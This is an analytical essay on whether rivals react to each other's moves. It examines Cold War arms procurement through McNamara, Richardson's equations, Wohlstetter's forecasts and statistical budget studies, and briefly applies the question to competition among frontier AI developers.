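# Do rivals react to each other? Testing the action-reaction hypothesis on Cold War arms procurement and frontier AI releases

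## What does it mean to say that rivals react to each other?

The action-reaction hypothesis is the claim that rivals' moves cause one another. A country buys a weapon, or a company launches a product, because its rival did, and would otherwise have acted at another time or not at all. Strategists have argued over this claim since the 1960s, and people now make it about the companies that build the most capable AI models. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, gave its best-known statement on 18 September 1967, in a speech to United Press International editors and publishers in San Francisco. He said that, whatever either superpower intended, "actions – or even realistically potential actions" by one would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Michael Krepon reprints the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) and calls it the best definition of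 the idea.

McNamara, who had run the Pentagon since January 1961, had not always thought this way. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to take the country's requirement for strategic forces (long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them) and "double it and buy it". According to his 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", the United States by then had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Four hundred of the warheads already on alert could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

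The US government could build no anti-ballistic-missile system, a "thin" one, or a "thick" one meant to stop a full Soviet attack. McNamara opposed the thick system because he expected the Soviets to react to it. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reports his argument that an enemy can beat any such defence by sending more warheads, or dummies, than there are interceptors. The Soviets would therefore add missiles until they had offset the defence, and the United States would have spent some $40 billion for no real improvement in security. According to Time magazine, supporters of the thick system estimated that a Soviet surprise attack would kill at least 120 million Americans behind a thin defence and 30 million behind a thick one. McNamara replied that the Russians would increase warhead production until the figure was 120 million again. He had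 made his argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June, but Kosygin showed little interest and said that Russia saw nothing provocative in defending itself.

Later in the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build the thin system, for about $5 billion, to defend against the missiles China might have by the mid-1970s.

It is hard to say what that decision was a reaction to. McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson listed the new Soviet defence around Moscow and Chinese nuclear progress among the events that had made the matter urgent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had pressed for missile defence for years. Time's *The ABM* later judged that Johnson's decision owed at least as much to domestic politics as to anything abroad. Morton Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, found the speech the most puzzling event in the whole affair.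 McNamara himself suggested another cause, a "mad momentum" in nuclear technology, by which he meant that if a weapon works well, people in many quarters press the government to buy it. The purchase therefore has at least four candidate causes, and choosing among them requires a more exact definition of a reaction.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson had written one decades earlier. Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker who did pioneering work on the mathematics of weather, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. They reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. If x and y are the arms of two countries, the model is:

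dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first line, dx/dt, is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. Three things determine it. The term ky is the reaction. The more arms the rival has, the faster this country arms, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term ax is the cost, which Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country already has, the harder it finds it to add more. The constant g is a standing motive that does not depend on the rival's forces. Richardson thought of it as grievance, positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one. The second line repeats all this for the other country with its own constants. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) quotes Richardson's description of the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He did not regard them as a picture of good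 policy.

Suppose that both countries have a = 0.3, k = 0.2 and g = 10, and that x and y are military spending in billions a year. When each spends 100, the rival's spending pushes a country's own up by 20, cost pulls it down by 30 and the standing motive adds 10. The sum is zero, so spending stays at 100. Two countries that ignore each other, with k = 0, g = 30 and the same a, also settle at 100, because cost pulls spending down by 30 and the standing motive adds 30. An observer who saw only the budgets could not tell the two pairs apart, so the level of spending, however high, is not evidence of a reaction.

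A change in one budget is more informative. Suppose only the rival's budget rises, from 100 to 110. In the first pair, the other country adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to its budget the next year. If the rival stays at 110, the country adds another 1.4 the year after and smaller amounts later, until its budget settles at about 106.7. In the second pair, the other country's budget doesn't change.

This reveals a reaction only if the initial change affects the rival alone. Suppose the standing motive rises from 30 to 33 in both of the countries that ignore each other, perhaps because a third power has begun to threaten them. Each adds 3 in the first year, and both end up at 110. Their budgets rise together, as they would in an arms race, even though k is zero throughout.

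Richardson's own test ran into this difficulty. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explains that he took the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and of Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Assuming that the two alliances had the same constants, he added their budgets together and plotted each year's increase against the total. The four points lay almost on a straight line, whose slope put k − a at about 0.73. A positive figure means that reaction outweighs cost. The equations then have no stable equilibrium, so each increase prompts a larger one and spending grows without limit. (In general, spending settles if ab is greater than kl, as in the first example, where 0.09 exceeds 0.04.) But the total could have followed the same line if each government's spending had simply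 led to more spending at home, and Smith points out that two sides responding to a third country could also produce such growth. Adding the budgets together removed the only evidence that might have settled the question, which was the order in which the alliances raised their spending.

The constant a in the model may stand for economic strain, the speed at which a ministry adjusts towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia, and the algebra is the same in each case. Richardson's equations also assume that a country responds at once, although a missile takes years to design and build. Later versions, such as the one in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), make a country's arming depend on what its rival had some time ago. The modeller chooses the length of that delay, and a test that uses the wrong delay will miss the reaction.

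### Other reasons for the same purchase

Some scholars reject the reaction term altogether. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, held that research into how individual weapons came about had left the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", and that armament follows the needs of each country's own institutions. In this domestic explanation, agencies defend their share of the budget, contractors want orders, and presidents face elections. John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull supported it for the Soviet side in a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the needs of the defence industry, where managers wanted steady production, had driven the Soviet build-up in numbers. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cites this finding against McNamara's view. However, the same study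 found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in the quality of weapons.

A common cause is something that moves both rivals at once, such as the third power in the example above. Technology can be a common cause when the same discovery becomes available to both. It can also act within a single country, as McNamara's "mad momentum" suggests, when engineers find that they can build something and then build it, whatever the enemy is doing. In Richardson's notation, all of these causes belong in g or in changes to g. They lead to different predictions about procurement, meaning the decision to buy a weapon and the spending that follows.

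| Explanation | What purchases should follow | Effect of a surprise move by the rival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The rival's forces, as the buyer's intelligence estimates describe them | New or larger purchases, once the news arrives |
| Domestic | Budgets, elections, agencies' shares, factories' need for orders | None, or a fresh argument for something already planned |
| Common cause | The shared condition, such as a third country's forces | None, once one allows for the shared condition |
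| Technology for its own sake | Successful tests, and the date at which a weapon becomes feasible | None |

The rows can overlap. When the Soviets began to build defences around Moscow, members of Congress and the Joint Chiefs pressed Johnson to match them. The pressure was domestic, and some of those who applied it had wanted the system anyway. But if they succeeded only because Moscow had moved first, the purchase was a reaction in the sense defined above, since it would not have come when it did without the Soviet move. The presence of a domestic lobby therefore does not rule out reaction. It also matters whether the lobby would have succeeded without the rival's move, and finding out usually requires records of the deliberations, because a budget series does not contain that information.

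Anticipation is the harder problem. McNamara's wording covers "realistically potential actions", so a government may react to what it expects a rival to do and buy first, which makes timing a poor guide to who is reacting to whom. McNamara's draft memorandum gives an example. The Soviet Union was installing protected intercontinental missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had forecast, but not beyond the "higher than expected" case on which the American programme was already based. A statistician who looked for an American response to those extra missiles might well find none, because the planners had provided for them in advance. Granger causality, a common statistical test, checks whether one series' past helps to predict another beyond what the other's own past predicts. It can miss a reaction that came early, and it can make a purchase made in expectation of a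 rival's move look like the cause of that move.

### Four claims that people run together

Hardly anyone denies that the superpowers competed. Trachtenberg and colleagues wrote their study to rebut critics of American nuclear programmes, but they grant that each side took account of the other's forces. Krepon, who takes the action-reaction idea seriously, writes on Arms Control Wonk that Washington and Moscow were not always in lockstep but "always competed". But competition requires only that each side wants to be ahead, or not to be behind. A country with a large g and a k of zero competes hard every year, even though its enemy's purchases have no effect on its own.

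Saying that rivals react means that k is above zero. McNamara made a stronger claim, because his word "necessarily" implies that every build-up provokes a response. A single weapon that the other side ignored would refute that claim, but would not refute the weaker one that responses are common. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist who later tested the idea against records of American forces and budgets, called the weaker claim a "portentous tautology", which is fair if any purchase that follows a rival's purchase counts as a reaction. The official historians Ernest May, John Steinbruner, Thomas Wolfe and Alfred Goldberg, writing for the Pentagon in 1981, thought the facts showed "complex patterns of mutual influence" rather than forces developed "only in direct immediate reaction to each other". Their finding seems compatible with a positive k but not with McNamara's "necessarily".

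Claiming that rivals overreact goes further than claiming that they react, because it requires a standard for how much would have been enough. McNamara had such a standard in mind when he complained of weapons bought out of all proportion to what prudence required. He also explained that the excess might arise because a planner must assume a "worst plausible case" about the enemy's forces and prepare for it. If both sides plan like this, each buys weapons against an enemy stronger than the real one, and the other must then plan for the surplus too. Richardson's equations cannot show whether this has happened, because a k of 0.2 may be too much in one situation and too little in another. Even a runaway race could consist of steps that each looked reasonable to the government taking it. Richardson himself suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g) was only defensiveness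 (k).

The claim with the most direct bearing on policy is that a rival would return restraint. The equations imply this because they treat increases and cuts symmetrically: if a rival's increase of 10 leads a country to add 2, a rival's cut of 10 leads it to cut 2. Governments may instead answer a build-up but treat a pause as a chance to catch up. Trachtenberg and colleagues call the claim that restraint is returned the "inaction-inaction" corollary. They report that they found no evidence for it, though they drew partly on interviews with former officials who had worked on the programmes in dispute. Several of those officials cited Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told a congressional committee in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If accurate, the remark is strong evidence against returned restraint. It also counts against Soviet reactions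 of any sort, because a country that builds in either case is not, on that evidence, reacting.

### The same question about AI developers

Economists have begun to include this kind of dependence in models of frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI systems at or near the best capability available. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development between zero and one and can change it at any time in response to the other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning) is for both to race at full speed. When it is high, the racing equilibrium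 disappears, but one with pauses, called pacing, remains. At intermediate levels of risk, both equilibria are possible, and a firm that would hold back if its rival were cautious will race if its rival races.

Others instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This implies a k of zero, because the developer races whether or not its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this assumption, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. So the two sides disagree about the value of k, which one can in principle observe.

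There is some laboratory evidence that rivals react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one that raised their own chance of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and the hypotheses they had registered, about the level of risk and the players' attitudes to it, were not supported. Volunteers playing a few rounds also face very different conditions from a company with investors and months-long training runs.

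Evidence about the companies themselves has to come from their actions: when they release models, what they charge, which safety rules they adopt or drop, and whether one slows down when another does. New models come out far more often than new missiles did, so a test has more data. But a lab's best system may exist for some time before outsiders hear of it. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The lag also means that a model's release date is later than the date the lab decided to build it, so a launch that comes a week after a rival's may have been in preparation for months.

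## What did Albert Wohlstetter find about American strategic spending?

Albert Wohlstetter (1913–1997) made the best-known attempt to check the action-reaction hypothesis against American forces and budgets. He worked at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and later taught at the University of Chicago. He never served as a government policymaker, but he helped introduce the distinction between a force that can strike first and one that can survive an attack and strike back. In 1965 McNamara gave him the Defense Department's highest honour. In 1974 he published two essays in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" and "Rivals but No 'Race'", disputing the action-reaction theory that McNamara had made famous. He restated the evidence and replied to his critics in "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?" (1976), which appears in Zarate and Sokolski's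 *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009).

### The theory he attacked

According to the theory, American officials overestimate the forces the Soviet Union will have in a few years and then, to be safe, plan for something worse. The United States therefore buys more than it needs. The Soviets respond to those purchases, which gives American officials new reason for alarm, and the cycle repeats at a higher level. Richardson had written the same equation for both countries and blamed neither, but American critics in the 1960s and 1970s put most of the blame on the United States, especially on its lead in technology.

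Wohlstetter collected examples of the claim that each side overestimates the other. Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, said, "We always underestimate our own capabilities and overestimate those of the other fellow." Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official who became Wohlstetter's main opponent, told a Senate subcommittee in 1971 that each side "must use worst case analysis". Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected in *Foreign Policy* that nobody believed overestimation was invariable. Wohlstetter replied by quoting Stone's own statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". He added that he had also tested the milder claim that officials tend to exaggerate, which a few low forecasts would not refute.

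The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes analysts making some judgements on a "most likely" basis and others on a "worst case" basis. It was an open question whether the resulting estimates were too high.

Wohlstetter also objected to looser talk of action and reaction, which he dismissed in 1974 as a "portentous tautology", according to Arms Control Wonk. As his 1976 essay shows, officials argued that the Soviets would not try to catch up in missiles, because they knew that the United States would respond and cancel the gain. McNamara also argued that if the United States built missile defences, the Soviets would inevitably respond with more missiles. Both forecasts could be true, since a government may protect its ability to retaliate without wanting to overtake anyone. But a theorist who uses the idea to explain both Soviet action and inaction, and decides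 only afterwards which to expect, can never be wrong. The chain that begins with overestimates could be proved wrong, because both the forecasts and counts of what the Soviets built are on record.

### Fifty-one forecasts

Every year the Secretary of Defense told Congress how many missiles and bombers he expected the Soviets to have several years later, and used the forecast to support his budget. Wohlstetter gathered all the long-range forecasts he could find from the start of 1962 to the start of 1972 and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast dates, up to mid-1972. He preferred the Secretary's forecasts to those of the CIA or the armed services because they came out regularly, gave numbers and dates, and covered weapons the United States could reliably count afterwards.

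He found 51 forecasts, which generally gave a range. In February 1962, for example, the Secretary expected the Soviets to have 350 to 650 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1967, and the midpoint proved too low. Across all the forecasts, the low end never exceeded the number the Soviets deployed, and the midpoint exceeded it twice. The high end reached that number in only 9 of the 51 forecasts, including 2 of the 11 for intercontinental missiles. The midpoints for submarine-launched missiles came to about three-quarters of the eventual number. Successive Secretaries also expected the Soviets to retire their bombers much faster than they did.

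Michael Nacht, in *Foreign Policy* in 1975, accepted that the forecasts had been low but thought they had improved. He compared the total number of missiles forecast with the total deployed, and the ratio did rise towards one. Wohlstetter used an invented case to show why this is misleading. If a country starts with no launchers and adds 100 every year, while a forecaster always predicts it will add 10, the first year's forecast is 10 against an actual total of 100, a ratio of 0.1. By the tenth year 900 launchers are already in place, so the forecast is 910 against an actual total of 1,000, and the ratio has risen to 0.91 even though the forecaster still predicts only 10 additions. When Wohlstetter compared predicted additions with actual additions, leaving out launchers that the Soviets had already finished or begun, the predictions averaged about a third of the true number, and the ratio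 tended to fall over time.

The evidence that the forecasts were too low seems solid. The evidence that they got worse is weaker, because Wohlstetter himself reports in his notes that there was no significant trend in either direction between 1965 and 1969. The 51 forecasts also weren't independent tests, since one department made them all, many covered the same few years, and an official who had misjudged Soviet plans in 1964 was likely to misjudge them in much the same way in 1965.

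Wohlstetter's result also depends on his starting date. A study that began in 1959 would have found overestimates followed by underestimates. In January 1964 McNamara warned Congress against exaggeration by citing three forecasts, made in 1959, 1960 and 1961, of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would have in mid-1963. All three were far too high, but they date from the "missile gap" episode, which ended before Wohlstetter's series begins. McNamara gave a forecast for 1967 along with his warning, and its midpoint was 120 launchers too low. Wohlstetter suspected that officials were over-correcting for an embarrassing mistake. Many of them also believed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to threaten a few American cities, and McNamara told an interviewer in April 1965 that there was "no indication" that they sought a force as large as the American one.

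Even the Air Force, whose forecasts in 1961 and 1962 exceeded both the official consensus and the eventual Soviet force, lowered its forecasts towards the consensus year by year. The two matched by the autumn of 1967, when the count of Soviet silos had just risen by 380 in twelve months.

So for most of the 1960s the first link in the chain was missing, at least for numbers of launchers. The second link, planning for worse than one expects, is harder to judge from these data because Wohlstetter compared Soviet forces with the forecasts, not with the larger threats that planners assumed. McNamara's 1967 memorandum shows that his planners had provided for a "higher than expected" Soviet force. If planners add a large enough margin to a low forecast, they can still buy weapons to counter an enemy stronger than the real one.

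Wohlstetter also left out the quality of the missiles. Warnke's grandson, also called Paul Warnke, makes this objection in Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), an exchange of letters with Gregory Jones, who had supplied many of the figures for the 1974 essays. He writes that the Johnson and Nixon administrations regularly overestimated Soviet progress on multiple warheads and missile accuracy. If he is right, officials expected too few Soviet missiles but overestimated their quality, and fear of that quality could have driven American purchases as easily as fear of the missiles' number. Wohlstetter had a reason for the omission, since analysts can count silos in satellite images but cannot easily measure a missile's accuracy from them, but it limits his finding to quantity.

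### Dollars, megatons and warheads

Wohlstetter's second test covered only the United States. He argued that a country that is racing must at least be increasing its strategic budgets and forces. He converted the Pentagon's figures for spending on strategic forces into 1976 dollars. Spending peaked at $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952, during the Korean War. It was between $24 billion and $28 billion a year from 1956 to 1962, then fell to $7.7 billion by 1976. The decline averaged 8 per cent a year from 1961. As a share of national output, strategic spending fell from about 2.5 per cent in the late 1950s to just under 0.5 per cent.

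Some arms-control advocates credited the fall to SALT I, the first Soviet-American agreement to limit strategic weapons. Wohlstetter pointed out that the two governments signed it in May 1972, after most of the fall had happened.

Wohlstetter thought that so many people wrongly believed the budget was rising because they noticed new weapons arriving but not old ones leaving service. In 1956 the Air Force had nearly 1,500 B-47 medium bombers and some 270 B-36 heavy bombers, counting reconnaissance versions, and it later retired all of them. Newspapers also reported record defence budgets without adjusting for inflation.

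The strategic budget fell by either of two methods of counting, but the size of the decline depends on what counts as strategic. The Pentagon's figure leaves out overheads such as intelligence and communications. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, assigned part of these overheads to the strategic forces, and that part grew from less than half of the forces' direct costs in the 1950s to more than one and a half times those costs in 1974. The 1962 budget was more than three times the 1976 budget by the Pentagon's figures, but nearly double by the Brookings method. Wohlstetter considered the Brookings allocation arbitrary. The overheads included medical care for retired servicemen, which he thought was unlikely to alarm the Soviet Union.

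Weapons are harder to add up than dollars. Adding up their explosive yields exaggerates the importance of large bombs, which waste much of their energy by hitting the area close to the target harder than needed to destroy it. Analysts therefore use "equivalent megatonnage", the sum of each weapon's yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds. An 8-megaton bomb counts as 4, and a 1-megaton warhead counts as 1.

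Suppose that a country retires one 8-megaton bomb and buys three 1-megaton warheads. Its total yield falls from 8 to 3 and its equivalent megatonnage from 4 to 3, while its number of warheads rises from one to three. One observer could report a large cut and another a threefold build-up, and both would have counted correctly. American forces changed in much this way, according to the figures in Zarate and Sokolski:

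| Measure of American strategic forces | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in 1976 dollars | $32.6 billion in 1952, $7.7 billion in 1976 | Down by three-quarters |
| Total explosive yield | Peak two and a half times the 1972 level | Down by 60 per cent |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Peak nearly double the 1972 level | Down by almost half |
| All warheads, offensive and defensive | Peak in 1964, about 30 per cent above 1972 | Down by about a quarter |
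| Offensive warheads only | From 1958–60 to 1972 | Up by about half |
| Average yield of an offensive warhead | From 1958–60 to 1972 | Down by more than three-quarters |
| Offensive bombers and missiles | Roughly the same number for many years | Level |
| Air-defence aircraft and missiles | Over 8,000 in 1959, under a seventh of that in 1972 | Down by more than 85 per cent |

Only one row goes up, and it is the one that Wohlstetter's critics thought most important. The younger Warnke writes that the essays don't account for how far the United States moved ahead of the Soviet Union in missile warheads once it began to put several on each missile, in the early 1970s. Wohlstetter's total for all warheads doesn't show this growth because the retirement of anti-aircraft weapons offset it. Wohlstetter answered that the arms-race theorists themselves considered defences especially provocative, so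 they could hardly leave out defensive warheads when the number fell. That is a fair reply to those theorists, but an anti-aircraft missile in New Jersey is still not equivalent to a warhead aimed at a Soviet silo. His series also stops in 1972, when the change to multiple warheads had only begun.

None of the rows measures accuracy. Halving a warhead's miss distance improves its chance of destroying a missile in a hardened silo about as much as multiplying its yield by eight. A country can therefore cut its spending and its total explosive yield and still become more dangerous to its rival's missiles. Wohlstetter told a Senate committee in 1969, when he was arguing for a defence of American missile silos, that their vulnerability was "extremely sensitive to the accuracy of the force attacking". A Soviet planner who worried about Soviet silos would have had good reason to ignore the American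 budget and watch American warheads and guidance systems.

### The dispute with Warnke

The elder Warnke answered Wohlstetter in "Apes on a Treadmill", published in *Foreign Policy* in the spring of 1975. Warnke was a lawyer who had joined the Pentagon under McNamara, and he later became President Carter's chief arms negotiator. In the passage that Jones quotes, Warnke wrote that Wohlstetter "cannot, of course, mean that the United States is backing up" while the Soviets pressed on, since both countries kept amassing weapons that no military purpose could explain. But Wohlstetter did mean that American strategic budgets and forces were shrinking, and he complained that Warnke had missed the point of a long article full of graphs showing the decline. The younger Warnke defends the sentence as deliberate irony about an absurd conclusion, but even if it was ironic, it does not explain why the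 budget fell.

Warnke's stronger argument for restraint did not depend on any Soviet reaction. Arms Control Wonk's *Paul Warnke*, a profile by Michael Krepon, describes the quarrel as "ostensibly over the meaning of numbers" but actually about what nuclear weapons could be used for. Warnke thought that calculations of how to fight a nuclear war were unsound, and that the United States should make sensible decisions even if the Kremlin made foolish ones. Data on past budgets could not refute this argument. However, Warnke also predicted that if the United States bought unnecessary weapons to strengthen its hand in negotiations, it would get "only a comparable response from the other side". Wohlstetter's figures do not test that prediction either, because they cover American spending and the prediction is about how the Soviets would react.

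People still disagree about what Wohlstetter wanted. In the exchange published by the Arms Control Association, Jones insists that Wohlstetter never said American spending was too low, and that he favoured reducing both forces to equal, lower totals. The younger Warnke replies that the essays were meant to push the United States into a build-up. The wording of the 1976 essay supports Jones, since Wohlstetter endorsed equal reductions there and wrote that American forces had on the whole improved as their cost fell. But in an unpublished draft of 1985, written with his wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, he complained that the Soviet Union had "raced forward while we moseyed back", which seems to fit the younger Warnke's account much better. The forecasts were too low whatever his motives, but his motives matter more for the choice of measures, where he had some freedom.

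### A reaction inside a falling budget

Wohlstetter did not think forecasting errors led automatically to any particular level of spending. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote his 1974 remark that American officials "sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right", and that neither kind of error necessarily expands a budget. A government that exaggerates a threat may decide that answering it is hopeless, much as McNamara had argued against a thick missile defence. A government that underestimates its rival may still react to the rival it believes it has, but too weakly.

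A falling budget does not rule out reaction either. Suppose a country in Richardson's model, with a = 0.3 and k = 0.2, spends 100 against a rival that also spends 100, and a standing motive of 10 keeps its budget steady. A war elsewhere then ends, and the standing motive drops to zero. The country cuts its spending by 10 in the next year if the rival's spending stays at 100, but by only 8 if the rival's spending rises to 110. The budget falls in both cases, but the rival's increase makes the second cut smaller. Measuring that effect requires an estimate of what the country would have spent if its rival's spending had not changed, and Wohlstetter's graphs do not include one.

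Wohlstetter's own account of American weapons includes a reaction to the Soviets. He explained the move from bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles as "basically a response to the formidable growth of Russian air defenses". The move reduced the total yield and coincided with a smaller budget. Wohlstetter used it to support the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that new technology lets a government meet a threat by redirecting its money instead of spending more. A test that counts only rising totals as reactions will miss cases like this.

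As with the forecasts, the period matters: Wohlstetter's evidence against an American race is strong for the 1960s and early 1970s but much weaker for the 1950s. His budget series peaks during the Korean War, and his graph of explosive yield climbs steeply before it falls, returning by 1972 to about its 1955 level. Someone who studied only the years up to the late 1950s would have seen American strategic forces growing very fast. It also costs more to build a large force than to keep one, so low spending in the 1970s partly reflects how much the United States had already bought.

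Later writers have sometimes claimed more than these findings support. In a 2020 article of his own, Trachtenberg credits Wohlstetter with proving that Washington did not set off an arms race with Moscow. But American totals cannot show why the Soviets spent what they did, since they might have been responding to one new American weapon while the rest of the force shrank. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, whom Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, compared the two sides in 1969. He put Soviet strategic spending at $16–18 billion a year and rising sharply, and American spending at $8–9 billion and falling. The only reaction he could see was a perverse one, in which the Soviets spent more because the Americans were spending less. Richard Perle, a Reagan administration official whom Wohlstetter had informally mentored, told the same researchers that McNamara's decision to stop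 at 1,000 Minuteman silos had contributed to the Soviet build-up, because it gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to design against. If Perle is right, the Soviets did react to the United States, but in the opposite direction from the one McNamara feared. Foster's figures would look the same, however, if the Soviets had simply followed their own plans.

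## Did statistical tests show American and Soviet budgets driving each other?

Wohlstetter's budget figures covered only the United States. From the 1970s, political scientists compared American and Soviet budgets year by year. Most found that each budget closely followed its own past levels and showed hardly any response to the rival's budget, which in Richardson's equations would put k, the strength of the reaction, close to zero. But this kind of test can completely miss a government's reaction to what it expects its rival to do. Some studies that allowed for expectations, used American estimates of Soviet spending or looked at one type of weapon at a time did find reactions.

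### How the test works

The economist Clive Granger proposed the standard test in 1969. An analyst forecasts a country's spending twice, first from its own past spending alone and then from both countries' past spending. If the second forecast is more accurate by more than chance would explain, statisticians say that the rival's spending "Granger-causes" the country's. The term overstates what the test shows, and Granger suggested in 1977 that "temporally related" would be a better one.

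Here are five years of invented budgets. In both of the right-hand columns, the country spends 100 plus half of whatever its rival spends above 100. The only difference is when it does so. (The rival spent 110 in the year before the table begins.)

| Year | Rival's budget | Country that reacts a year later | Country that reacts in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
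| 3 | 110 | 100 | 105 |
| 4 | 110 | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | 100 | 105 | 100 |

For the country that reacts a year later, its own previous budget doesn't help forecast the next one. After a year at 100, it spends 100 once and 105 once, and the same is true after a year at 105. The best forecast is therefore always 102.5, which is wrong by 2.5 every time. Adding the rival's previous budget reduces the error to zero, because the country spends 100 whenever that budget was 100 and 105 whenever it was 110. The test therefore correctly finds a reaction.

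Suppose instead that the government learns of its rival's plans early enough to respond in the same year's budget, as in the last column. Whether the rival spent 100 or 110 the year before, the country spends 100 once and 105 once. The rival's last budget therefore no longer improves the forecast, and the error stays at 2.5. The test detects no reaction, although the country still responds to every increase, by the same amount as before and sooner. If it responded a year before the rival's increase, the test would identify the reacting country as the cause.

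An analyst could add the rival's budget for the same year, which in this example would bring the error back to zero. In real data, though, two budgets might rise in the same year because the first country reacts to the second, the second reacts to the first, or both react to a third. Economists call this the identification problem. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) surveys it along with three others: how to specify the equations, how to allow for expectations, and whether the strength of a reaction stays the same over the period studied. All four affect the Cold War results.

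### Budgets that followed their own past

Early studies did not separate reaction from domestic causes. In 1973, John Lambelet found a reaction in strategic weapons that was strongest after two years, but he did not test the domestic explanation against it. David Wagner, Ronald Perkins and Rein Taagepera found in 1975 that an arms-race model and an incremental model fitted Richardson's own data equally well. In an incremental model, officials start from last year's budget, agencies push it up, and competition between them keeps the increase small. Charles Ostrom compared the same two explanations in 1977, using total American and Soviet defence spending from 1954 to 1975, and found that both did about as well as a random model.

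Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, reviewed these studies and tried to improve on them by leaving out tanks, warships and soldiers' pay and comparing only what each superpower spent on offensive strategic forces (missiles, bombers, missile submarines and their nuclear explosives) from 1952 to 1976. They predicted each country's spending from its own spending the year before and from its rival's. Because the Soviet government set its budget in January and the American government announced its own in July, they compared each American budget with the Soviet one for the same year, and each Soviet budget with the American one for the year before. The test therefore allows for a fairly quick American response.

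The table shows the change in a country's spending, in dollars, associated with one extra dollar of its own or its rival's past spending. The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is. If the equation is right, the true figure usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Budget to be explained | Effect of own spending a year before | Effect of rival's spending | Standard error of rival's effect | Variation explained |
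|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1952–76 | 0.64 | −0.35 | 0.20 | 72% |
| Soviet, 1952–76 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 95% |
| American, without 1952–54 and 1965 | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.13 | 92% |
| Soviet, without 1952–54 and 1965 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 94% |

Every figure in the column for the effect of the rival's spending is negative, but in an arms race these figures should be positive. Taken literally, they mean that each extra dollar of Soviet spending went with about 35 cents less American spending. Kugler and colleagues also tried delays of two to five years, which gave weaker results. In a separate analysis that allowed for cycles in American spending, they found the two trends almost independent. They concluded that the nuclear arms race was a "chimera" and that domestic pressures determined each country's spending.

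Their evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They take the large effect of last year's budget as a measure of domestic politics, but their appendix shows that a model with domestic pressure and a model without it lead to equations of the same form. Suppose the Soviet government faced no domestic pressure and responded only to the total American stockpile. Strategic weapons last for fifteen to twenty years, so this year's stockpile is much like last year's, and a Soviet budget designed to answer it would also be much like last year's. A country that only reacted to its rival could therefore have a large figure in the first column. The evidence against reaction is in the second column, where the figures have the wrong sign.

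Kugler and colleagues tried to isolate domestic pressure by subtracting from the first column the part that comes from weapons wearing out slowly. They assumed that part was 0.75, which left about −0.11 for the United States and 0.18 for the Soviet Union, and inferred that the groups who wanted more strategic weapons were far more effective in Moscow than in Washington. But the appendix gives plausible values from 0.63 to 0.86. At the low end, American domestic pressure is roughly zero, and at the high end, Soviet pressure falls to 0.07. The gap between the countries stays the same, but the estimate for each country depends mostly on the value assumed.

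The American estimate of −0.45, in the third row, is more than three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may mean that the United States spent less because the Soviets spent more, as Richard Foster had suspected in 1969. It could also reflect the fact that American strategic spending fell for most of the period while Soviet spending rose. Two series that drift in opposite directions can produce a negative estimate even if neither influences the other. Smith and colleagues discuss the methods that economists have since developed for drifting series, which check whether two budgets keep returning to a stable relation with each other.

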